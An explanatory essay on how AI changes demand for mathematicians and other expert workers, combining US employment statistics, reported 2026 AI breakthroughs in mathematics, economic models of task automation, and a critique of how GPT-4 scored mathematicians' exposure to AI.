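# How AI Affects Demand for Mathematicians and Other Expert Workers

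## How mathematicians earn a living and what AI can now do in their field

Language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work that employers pay highly trained people to do. Economists want to know whether that will raise or lower demand for these workers, and which occupations will be affected first. Most of their evidence comes from large occupations such as programming. Mathematics is much smaller, but in 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best human researchers for decades, so the field offers an early look at what happens to a profession when AI becomes that capable. The effect on mathematicians depends largely on who pays them and what those payers think they are buying.

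### Who pays mathematicians

American universities awarded 2,004 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles*. Of these, 921 were in mathematics proper, 442 in applied mathematics and 641 in statistics. Half of the recipients held temporary visas, and the typical recipient was 29 and had spent almost six years in the programme.

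About 38,500 people with such doctorates worked in the United States in 2023. The center's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by field of doctorate* lists 19,900 of them at four-year colleges and universities, 13,050 at for-profit companies and 1,200 in the federal government. Including statisticians raises the company figure. The center's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* lists 17,100 people whose doctorate was in mathematics itself, of whom 10,950 worked in education and 5,700 in business (which here includes nonprofits).

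The typical research mathematician works for a university, and universities pay mainly for teaching. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Postsecondary Teachers*, expects the number of college and university mathematics teachers to grow by 2% between 2024 and 2034. It says growth in college teaching generally depends on enrolment and on state and local budgets, and it does not list research as a reason. Of the new mathematics PhDs who went straight into a job in 2024, 57.1% expected mainly to teach and 25.0% to do mainly research and development, according to the center's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. For new statistics PhDs, the figures were 16.5% and 59.5%.

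At large universities, full-time professors spend much of their time on research, especially if they have tenure, which protects them from dismissal without just cause. The same salary covers their research and teaching. Students and state legislatures supply much of the money, and part of it pays for research that few of them will ever read.

Public grants and private foundations pay for much of the rest, including summer salaries, doctoral students, conferences, time off from teaching, and postdocs, which are temporary research jobs after the doctorate. In the United States, the National Science Foundation is the main public source and the Simons Foundation the best-known private one. These funders can change their funding quickly, so their decisions in 2025 and 2026 matter most to people in temporary posts.

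The federal survey does not divide mathematicians who work for companies by industry, but the familiar employers are trading firms, technology companies and security businesses, which hire mainly for cryptography, as does the National Security Agency. The AI industry now hires mathematicians too, so AI has so far added to the demand for at least some of them. Quanta Magazine reported in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that mathematicians have been leaving universities for OpenAI, Google, and startups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. One of them, Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, took leave to join OpenAI a few months after he used ChatGPT to settle a question in optimization theory that dated from 1983.

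### Two official occupations

Anyone who looks up "mathematicians" in the official job statistics will find almost none of these people. In May 2025 the country had 2,030 jobs for mathematicians and 47,670 for college and university mathematics teachers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). (The bureau's forecasts use a different series, with 2,400 and 58,900 for 2024. The ratio is about the same.)

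The gap comes mostly from labelling. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, puts people who "do a combination of teaching and research" under *Mathematical Science Teachers, Postsecondary*, so it classifies research professors as teachers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* includes research in fundamental mathematics in its definition of a mathematician. But the bureau's *Mathematicians and Statisticians* shows that half of the people in that category work for the federal government and only 17% for state colleges and universities. Their median pay in May 2024 ranged from $62,090 at those colleges to $179,630 in aerospace manufacturing. The bureau expects their number to fall by 1% by 2034 and says demand for them depends partly on federal funding.

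Researchers who score occupations by how much of their work AI could do usually take O*NET's occupations one at a time, so a high score for "mathematicians" describes a couple of thousand people, half of them federal employees. Mathematics professors are scored separately, as teachers.

### Theorems are free

Mathematicians post their papers online for anyone to read, journals pay them nothing, and US law does not allow a patent on a theorem as such. A good theorem earns its author money indirectly, by building a reputation that leads to posts and grants. The most important point in an American academic career is the tenure decision, which comes up to seven years after the first faculty appointment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it is based on research, contribution to the institution, and teaching.

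Competition for tenure-track posts is severe. Of the 811 new mathematics PhDs who reported their plans in 2024, 40.7% were going to a postdoc, 27.4% had a job and 29.6% were still looking, according to the center's figures. Based on its percentages, only about 43 of the 811 went straight into a tenure-track post. Many people get such a post after one or more postdocs, but *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that few doctorates lead to a permanent faculty position.

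The job market for new mathematicians tightened before AI could prove results that hiring committees would notice. In 2004, 256 of the 350 new PhDs in mathematics and statistics who had a job other than a postdoc were going into academia. In 2024 the figure was 260 of 675, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, so nearly all the growth was in jobs outside academia. The center also found that the share of new PhDs in these fields with definite job commitments fell by six percentage points between 2023 and 2024.

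AI can reduce the value of a theorem as evidence that its author deserves a job. Theorems have no market price, so this differs from the way a cheap import competes with a factory by pushing down the price of its goods.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

In the summer of 2025, AI's best-known achievement in mathematics was still in a school competition, the International Mathematical Olympiad, where several models solved five of the six problems. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to get their models to answer ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had picked the questions because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine reported that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

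The famous open problems began to go in May. Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, lists the main results of that summer:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős from 1946, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane.
- On July 10 a public OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, in about an hour.
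- On July 20 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old.
- On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results and put the cost of the computing needed to find them at roughly $2,000.

Howlett (2026) wrote in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that any one of July's big results would have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier. On September 8, mathematicians working with Anthropic and OpenAI models solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Saunders, 2026, *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*).

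The scale of AI's work in mathematics changed in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). The model therefore made progress on about one problem in eleven, which is remarkable for a machine that can try every problem on the list, though it would be a low rate for a person who chose a problem carefully.

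On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) and a second post by Mowshowitz that month. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

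*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (early December 2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can be a matter of clever search, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

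### Tasks, exposure, substitutes and complements

Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, such as checking proofs or grading exams. An occupation's exposure is the degree to which AI could do its tasks or speed them up. High exposure could leave people with less work or more, so it does not by itself predict job losses. AI is a substitute for human work when it lowers demand for that work, and a complement when it raises demand.

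The same tool can substitute for a worker's labour in some tasks and complement it in others, as in Ryu's work on the 1983 problem. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs with useful steps in them. He checked each attempt and fed the correct parts back, and after about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version. The model substituted for the labour of thinking up steps and complemented his checking, since its output was of little use without somebody who could tell good steps from bad ones.

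That was October 2025. When a proof arrives in Lean, a computer does the checking as well, and about 45% of the papers that OpenAI posted a year later came with code of this kind, according to the Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. For those papers, the task that had made Ryu indispensable no longer needed a person. (Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant by the problem, but that is a much smaller job.)

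Other parts of a mathematician's job, such as choosing what to ask and explaining what an answer means, look different. Terence Tao argued at a workshop in September that mathematicians have always wanted both answers and understanding, and that until recently the only way to answer a hard question was to understand it. Now, he said, "there's a decoupling" (quoted in Saunders). Someone with no expertise in an area can get a correct answer from a model without anyone understanding the question better. Choosing questions and explaining answers were always part of the job, but hiring committees did not have to value them separately from the proof.

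How exposure to AI affects demand also depends on a worker's mix of tasks, so two people in the same department with the same skills can face very different prospects. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a professor spends half her time teaching, 30% on research and the rest on administration, and that AI takes over half of the research. That frees 15% of her hours, but the university still has as many calculus students to teach. For a postdoc who only does research, the same change frees half the working week, and whoever funds the post may start to question the need for it.

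### How mathematics compares with other expert work

The evidence on AI and expert labour comes mainly from a handful of other occupations: programmers, economists, scientists of various kinds, and financial and market analysts. All of them work mostly with text, numbers or code, which is the material that language models handle best. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these figures for May 2025, with physicists standing in for the scientists:

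| Occupation | Jobs | Mean annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,030 | $129,260 |
| College and university mathematics teachers | 47,670 | $91,550 |
| Economists | 17,790 | $142,130 |
| Physicists | 20,430 | $171,180 |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | $105,170 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 361,980 | $116,800 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 899,580 | $89,490 |

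Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett that his field "may be the canary in the coal mine" for many others. There is a good case for this, because in most occupations people can argue for years about whether AI does the work as well as an expert. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles that argument, at least for proving things, and leaves the economic question of whether anyone still wants to pay the experts.

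But mathematics is an unusual case. Alberto argues that AI advanced there early because mathematics is the most verifiable of the major fields of knowledge. Developers can tell right answers from wrong ones, so they can reward a model for right answers during training. Programming is the next most verifiable, because developers can run and test code. A market analyst's report on what customers will want next year has no such check, so progress there may well be slower and harder to notice.

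Mathematics departments are also funded differently from businesses. A software firm that can produce code more cheaply may sell more of it and hire more programmers, and a bank can weigh an analyst's salary against the profit from her advice. A mathematics department has no sales to guide it, so its funders have to decide what they value. Its hiring therefore depends more on argument and habit than a business's does.

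Employment of mathematicians is hard to measure. A change of 50 jobs among 2,030 mathematicians is about the size of the sampling error the bureau reported in 2023. The bureau's estimates also combine six half-yearly surveys over three years, so the May 2025 figures include data from as early as November 2022. The May 2029 estimate will be the first based entirely on surveys taken after the summer of 2026.

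## What economic models predict when AI does expert tasks

Official counts will not fully reflect 2026 until about 2029, so any forecast of demand for mathematicians before then has to rely on a model. Economists' models differ on who gains and who loses, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what work AI leaves to people and how buyers respond when expert work becomes cheap.

### Hours, prices and elasticity

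Suppose a project, such as a contract or a statistical analysis, takes one unit of an expert's time, and this time is its only cost. AI then does a share s of the work for free, so each project needs 1 − s units of expert time. If competition makes sellers pass on the saving, the price falls to 1 − s times its old level.

What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, buyers now want (1 − s)^(−e) times as many projects as before. Total expert hours are the number of projects multiplied by the hours each one takes:

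hours = (1 − s)^(−e) × (1 − s) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

With s = 0.6, so that AI does 60% of the work, the results relative to the old level are:

| Elasticity e | Price | Projects | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 3.95 | 1.58 |

AI does the same thing in all three rows, but an occupation's hours can fall by more than a third or rise by more than half, depending only on how buyers respond to a lower price.

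In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that would be true and points out that lawyers might instead have less legal work and need fewer people to do it. In the simple formula, Amodei's suggestion holds when e = 1, because hours then stay the same however large s becomes. If e is 0.5 and s is 0.9, hours fall to 32% of their old level.

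An elasticity of demand above one is not always enough to keep expert hours from falling, because expert time is rarely the only cost. If expert time makes up half the price of a project and AI replaces 60% of that time, the price falls by only 30%. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers then want 1.71 times as many projects, and total expert hours fall by 32%. Elasticity would have to be about 2.6 to keep hours steady. Hours can also fall if sellers keep part of the saving as profit, because the price then drops less and demand grows less.

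Theorems have no market price, so in mathematics the outcome depends on how universities and foundations respond. A funder that spends a fixed budget behaves as if e were 1, while a funder that wants a fixed amount of research behaves as if e were 0, so hours fall to 40% of their old level.

### When no human task is left

The formula breaks down at s = 1 when e is 1 or more. For e = 1.5, it gives 3.2 times the old hours when AI does 90% of the work and 10 times when AI does 99%, and the result grows without limit as s approaches 1. But at s = 1 people have no work left to do, so hours are zero. For e = 1, the formula gives 0^0 at s = 1, which has no useful meaning here. For e below 1, it falls continuously to zero. So in markets where demand responds most strongly to price, employment could be rising fastest just before it falls to zero.

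More elaborate models have the same feature. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models the whole economy. In its model, wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they rise at first as the economy becomes more productive. If tasks have a maximum complexity, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse. If there is no maximum and enough tasks are highly complex, wages rise forever.

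This makes forecasting harder. Even good payroll records come from the period when s was below 1, so a rising trend in them doesn't rule out a later collapse. It would be more useful to know which tasks still need a person and how quickly AI is improving at them.

Employers also have a reason to push towards s = 1. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the employer pays the $10 million and keeps paying the worker. If it is the last task, the employer saves the whole salary. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk than jobs with many, even when their average exposure is the same. Imas's examples are truck drivers, who have few tasks, and management consultants, who have many. In mathematics, the equivalents are research postdocs and professors.

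### Expert and inexpert tasks

The formula also treats every hour of an expert's work as the same, but the 60% that AI takes over could be the drudgery or the hardest part. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it matters a great deal which part it is. In their model, each task requires a certain level of expertise, and workers can do only tasks at or below their own level. Everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter.

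Suppose 100 people have expertise spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a job consists of an easy task at level 0.3 and a hard one at level 0.8, each taking half the day. Only the 20 people with expertise of at least 0.8 can do the job. In this example, e is 2 and the machines are treated as free.

- If AI takes over the easy task, the same 20 people do twice as much of the hard one. Output doubles, and the price has to fall to 0.71 of its old level before buyers will take it all. Each worker brings in 2 × 0.71 = 1.41 times as much as before, so pay rises.
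- If AI takes over the hard task, 70 people can do what is left. If they all take the job, output rises sevenfold and the price falls to 0.38. Each worker brings in 0.76 times as much as before, so employment more than triples while pay falls by about a quarter.

Two American occupations that computers changed a great deal went in these opposite directions between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping of accounting clerks, and the problem-solving remained. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks and left counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018,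 and they measured the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. (The raw word counts made "mop" look like an expert term, so they corrected them with a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know.)

The prediction about pay depends on demand being elastic. If e were 0.5 in the example, buyers would take the doubled output only at a quarter of the old price, and each of the 20 experts would bring in half as much as before, even though AI had taken over only their drudgery. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above one. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for their work was saturated, though that alone would not explain why the remaining clerks earned 39% more.

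The model alone does not explain why the number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third. In the example, losing the easy task does not disqualify anybody, and the model keeps employment constant in such an occupation. Employment falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a more recent test by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who studied job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, wages rose slightly for jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI, as the expertise model predicts. The paper concludes that this contradicts the idea that entry-level work is most vulnerable. That conclusion goes too far, because in Autor and Thompson's account, jobs become harder to enter as their pay rises. Rising wages are therefore what we would expect if beginners were having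 trouble getting in.

Finding proofs has been the expert task of research mathematicians. If AI takes over that task and the remaining work of stating problems and explaining answers takes less training, the model predicts more mathematicians on lower pay. If choosing good problems is harder than proving things, and only people who can do it stay in the occupation, the model predicts fewer mathematicians on higher pay.

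The model assumes that an occupation can grow when its work becomes cheaper. That may well be true of mathematicians' jobs in companies, but university budgets and enrolment limit the number of university posts. Lowering the expertise required for those posts would mostly increase the number of applicants, which is already large.

The expertise model holds each job's tasks fixed, but employers can also change which tasks belong to which job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that an employer may keep a top job intact and eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a department could keep its professors and stop hiring postdocs.

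### When every step must be done well

In many jobs, one bad step ruins the result. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI. In this model, as Imas describes it, the value of a worker's output is found by multiplying together the quality of each of her tasks, and the quality of a task depends on how much time she spends on it.

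In a simple example, a worker has five tasks and five hours. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the five qualities. If she spends one hour on each task, her output is 1. Now AI takes over three of the tasks, again 60% of the job, and does them as well as she did. She spends two and a half hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. In the simple task model, output would rise only to 2.5. The difference comes from what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus effect. She spends the time she saves on the remaining tasks, which makes them better, and the improvements multiply.

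Output can rise even if the AI does its three tasks less well than the worker did. If it does them at quality θ, output is 6.25 × θ^3, which is above the old level as long as θ is more than about 0.54.

In the same model, the value a worker adds can rise as AI improves and then fall to zero. Suppose AI does four of the five tasks at quality θ, and the worker spends all five hours on the last one. Output is 5 × θ^4 with her and θ^5 if AI does the last task as well, so she adds θ^4 × (5 − θ). That comes to 4 when θ is 1, 162 when θ is 3 and 256 when θ is 4, then drops quickly to 0 when θ is 5.

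Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Their conclusion holds only while people still do at least one of the essential tasks better than AI. In their model, workers gain mainly through higher pay, and whether the number of jobs grows still depends on the elasticity of demand. Imas gives the example of a firm with 10 workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make 10 and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm keeps one worker.

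A mathematical proof fits the O-ring idea unusually well, since a single wrong step can make it worthless. When Ernest Ryu worked with ChatGPT, the model's speed made his checking more valuable, but Lean can now do the checking. It isn't clear that choosing the question and explaining the answer multiply the proof's value in the same way, since a correct proof is still correct even if nobody has explained it.

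The tasks of a professor's whole job are even less connected. If she spent the hours that AI saves her on better lectures, her research would not be worth more. Even where the focus effect does operate, a patron raises pay only if it chooses to. A foundation can pay the same stipend for much better work, whereas a company that wanted a consultant's improved advice would have to outbid other companies for it.

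### Routine questions and frontier questions

The models so far cover one kind of expert at a time. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models routine and exceptional experts working alongside AI. A manager receives questions at various distances d from existing knowledge and sends each to whoever can give the most valuable answer. Routine experts extrapolate from existing knowledge, and the value of their answers, 1 − d/q, falls to zero at distance q. "Geniuses" work the answer out from scratch, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance, so their answers are worth 1 − ηd². AI works the same way, and its answers are worth 1 − η_AI·d². The supply of AI is unlimited, but human geniuses are scarce.

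Let q be 0.4, η be 1 and η_AI be 3, so that distant questions are harder for AI than for a human genius. The most distant question is 0.5 away.

| Distance from known answers | Routine expert | AI | Human genius | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

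Before AI, the manager assigns the few geniuses to questions around distance 0.4, where routine experts are no longer useful and a genius's answer is still worth 0.84. Once AI arrives, the geniuses move to the most distant questions, because their lead over AI is largest there. Routine experts keep their questions for a while, since contracts and habits change slowly. In the long run they lose all of them, because AI does better than they do at every distance.

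This holds exactly when η_AI is at most 1/q², which is 6.25 here. If η_AI were 8, routine experts would keep only the questions at distances between 0.31 and 0.40, at the edge of what they can do. The questions closest to existing knowledge would go to AI first, even though they might seem like the safest routine work.

The good outcome for the best human experts depends on the assumption that η_AI is at least as large as η, meaning that AI is never better than they are. If η_AI were 0.5, AI would outperform them everywhere, by the widest margin at the frontier. Because AI is unlimited in the model, the manager would then have no reason to send them any work.

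The assumption may hold for some time for work that is hard to check, such as predicting what customers will want. After the results of 2026, it looks doubtful for proving theorems, though it is perhaps safer for choosing and explaining problems. The model also predicts that routine workers will be displaced. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the evidence for this mixed, although payroll data show falling early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI.

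In one respect the model fits a patron, such as a research funder, better than a business, because it has no customers or prices, only a manager who wants the largest total value of answers. But it also leaves out wages. At distance 0.1 a human genius is worth 0.02 more than AI, and without wages in the model we can't tell whether that difference would cover her salary.

The model also assumes that every question is worth answering and that a perfect answer is always worth 1. That may be roughly true of a hospital's diagnoses, but it is in dispute for patrons of mathematics, since many people would pay to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and few would pay for a solution to the 300th most discussed problem.

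### Workers, solvers and AI colleagues

Experts usually work in organisations where beginners handle ordinary cases and pass the difficult ones up. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study how AI affects such hierarchies. Each person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems she can solve alone. Workers take on problems and ask a solver for help with the ones they can't solve. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer, so one solver can help 1/(h(1 − z)) workers of knowledge z. If h = 0.5, that is 4 workers who can solve half of their problems alone, or 20 who can solve nine-tenths of them.

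AI enters as a very large number of identical agents that all have the same knowledge. They can work alone, serve as workers or serve as solvers. Because some of them work alone, renting an agent costs exactly what it produces, and a person with the same knowledge cannot earn more than that. The equations give these wages when knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is 0.5, with one unit of output worth 1:

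| Person's knowledge | No AI | AI with knowledge 0.425 | AI with knowledge 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.425 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The person whose knowledge matches the AI's always loses. An AI with a typical worker's knowledge (the middle column) competes with workers and gives experts cheap staff, so the most knowledgeable people gain. An AI with a solver's knowledge (the last column) competes with mid-ranking experts, and people at both ends gain, because beginners get a cheap adviser and the top experts supervise capable agents. The top wage in this column is about 2, because a person of knowledge 1 can supervise 13.3 agents that each solve 85% of their problems, and she adds 0.15 to the expected output of each (13.3 × 0.15 ≈ 2).

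If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but the best experts earn less and total output is lower than with autonomous agents. The ChatGPT that Ryu used in 2025 was close to this kind of adviser. The model that wrote OpenAI's manuscripts a year later was much closer to an autonomous agent.

The AI in the middle column also harms beginners in a way separate from competition. The most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising AI agents, so the people who remain workers get help from someone less capable. Ide and Talamàs cite field research finding that junior analysts at investment banks now have less contact with senior partners.

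*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this over time. Automating beginners' tasks raises output immediately but can slow later growth, because beginners learn from the experts they work for. Growth can slow even if no beginner loses a job, as long as the pool of mentors gets worse. Beginners would pay for good mentors out of their future earnings if they could, but mostly they can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. Doctoral students are in this position when they earn an adviser's attention by proving lemmas for a joint paper.

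All of these wage predictions assume there is more work than people and AI together can do, so nobody in the model is unemployed. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs assume instead that there is more computing power than work for it to do. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it cannot solve. They also note that if AI could solve every problem, the best experts would be worse off too.

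Mathematicians will never run out of questions, but that is not enough to satisfy this assumption. An opportunity in the model produces something that somebody will pay for, at a price that never falls however much the economy produces. Mathematics depends on patrons, so the number of such opportunities depends on their budgets, and AI's ability to answer more questions is no reason for that number to grow. If patrons keep paying for about the same amount of mathematics and AI can supply it, the extension with unemployment is the better guide, and in it the people who still have work are those who can do something the AI cannot.

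## Scoring occupations by their tasks

To apply any of these models to a real occupation, an economist has to know which of its tasks AI can do. Official statistics don't record that, so researchers estimate it by judging whether AI can do each task that O*NET lists for the occupation. The best-known judgements come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The initials stand for both generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

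Mathematicians rank first among American occupations in one version of the scores, with a perfect 1.000. That score depends on 11 judgements by a language model, and small changes in the method can lower it.

### What the raters had to decide

The version of O*NET that Eloundou and colleagues used lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For each task, a rater had to decide whether access to a language model would let a worker finish in half the time or less, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop. The model they had in mind could read and write text, take in up to 2,000 words, and know nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. They chose from four labels:

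- E0 means that the model can't halve the time, or that the quality would fall. Tasks that need a lot of in-person contact also belong here.
- E1 means that the model alone, in a chat window, can halve the time. Examples include writing code, translating and summarising medium-length documents.
- E2 means that a chat window isn't enough, but that software built around the model could halve the time. An example is a tool that searches a company's own files.
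- E3 means that the worker would also need a system that handles images. Eloundou and colleagues treat these tasks as E2 in their analysis.

They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

People and an early version of GPT-4 both did the rating. The people were the authors, who labelled the clearly physical work, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly labelled O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", general descriptions that several occupations can share, usually without knowing which occupation they were judging. For example, the activity of carrying out sales or other financial transactions covers both casino cashiers and online merchants, but only the merchants do it entirely at a computer. GPT-4 labelled every task and was given the occupation with each one.

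People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chat window alone was enough (E1) for 80.8% of tasks. But each gave only about 15% of tasks that label, so random labeling at those rates would have produced about 75% agreement. The published figures imply that GPT-4 chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that people labeled E1. Across all three labels (E0, E1 and E2), the two agreed 65.6% of the time. When GPT-4 relabeled the tasks using a slightly reworded rubric, it matched its earlier labels 76.0% of the time.

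Average scores for whole occupations agree more closely than scores for individual tasks, because task errors partly cancel out. They cancel less in an occupation with few tasks.

### Three scores from one set of labels

Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into marks, and an occupation's score is the average mark of its tasks:

score = (sum of the marks for all tasks) / (number of tasks)

They calculate three versions, which differ only in the mark for E2:

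| Score | E0 | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| β (beta) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ζ (zeta) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They treat α as a lower bound, which counts only what a chat window can do, and ζ as an upper bound, which assumes that somebody has built all the extra software. β gives half marks for E2 because that software takes further investment. (Some of their tables also give tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones.)

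Very different jobs can get the same β. Economists have 13 tasks and score 0.500, or 6.5 marks out of 13. They would get that score if extra software could speed up every task and a chat window alone could speed up none. They would also get it if a chat window could speed up six tasks, extra software could speed up one more, and neither could speed up the other six. In the first case, economists should expect little change until somebody builds the software, whereas in the second they could already do six of their 13 tasks much faster.

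The choice of score also changes the result for the US workforce as a whole. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that about 1.8% of US jobs have more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone. With added software, the figure is just over 46%.

### How mathematicians reached 1.000

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) list the scores of 923 occupations in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* and use them to argue that the trouble in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT came out. The scores run from 0.000 for dishwashers and pile driver operators to 1.000 for mathematicians. Blockchain engineers come next at 0.971, then court reporters and captioners at 0.964 and proofreaders at 0.955. These figures match GPT-4's β, so the ranking reflects GPT-4's ratings rather than the human raters'.

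No task can earn more than one mark, so a score of 1.000 means that GPT-4 gave E1 to all 11 tasks. Singulariki's *Perform computations and apply methods of numerical analysis to data*, a page on a website that compiles public data about occupations, shows that label for the task in its title and names the other ten. Anyone can try the rubric on them, with the model of 2023 in mind:

- Performing computations on data: The model can write the necessary code, so E1 is easy to defend.
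- Writing reports, publishing papers and presenting at conferences: Writing is one of the rubric's own examples of E1. A conference talk needs a person in the room, but it takes much less time than the paper, so E1 is still reasonable.
- Keeping up with the field by reading journals, talking to other mathematicians and going to conferences: Many papers are longer than 2,000 words, and the rubric puts summaries of long documents under E2. The model also knew nothing about the past year, and it couldn't attend a conference. E2 is the most that a strict rater would give.
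- Doing research in traditional areas such as algebra and geometry: This should be E0, because no model of 2023 could halve the time it takes to prove a new theorem.

GPT-4 may have had a reason to be generous about research. The published rubric includes a sample answer for computer scientists who apply theoretical expertise to create new technology. The sample gives them E1, on the grounds that a model can learn theoretical expertise in training. A rater who follows that example will give E1 to almost any theoretical work, whether or not the model can do it. (GPT-4 worked from a slightly modified rubric, so it's hard to say how much the example mattered.)

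A strict rater might give E2 to keeping up with the field, E0 to research in traditional areas and to the closely related task of developing new mathematical principles, and E1 to the other eight tasks. The occupation would then score 8.5 out of 11, for a β of 0.773, with an α of 0.727 and a ζ of 0.818. That β would place mathematicians close to file clerks, who score 0.763.

The human raters were also stricter than GPT-4. They gave mathematicians 100% on ζ, so they thought AI could speed up every task with the right software. But mathematicians are not in the human raters' top five on β, where animal scientists came fifth with 77.8%. A ζ of 100% means every task is E1 or E2, so β = 0.5 + α/2, and a β of at most 77.8% gives mathematicians an α of at most 55.6%. The raters therefore thought that at least four-tenths of a mathematician's tasks would need more than a chat window.

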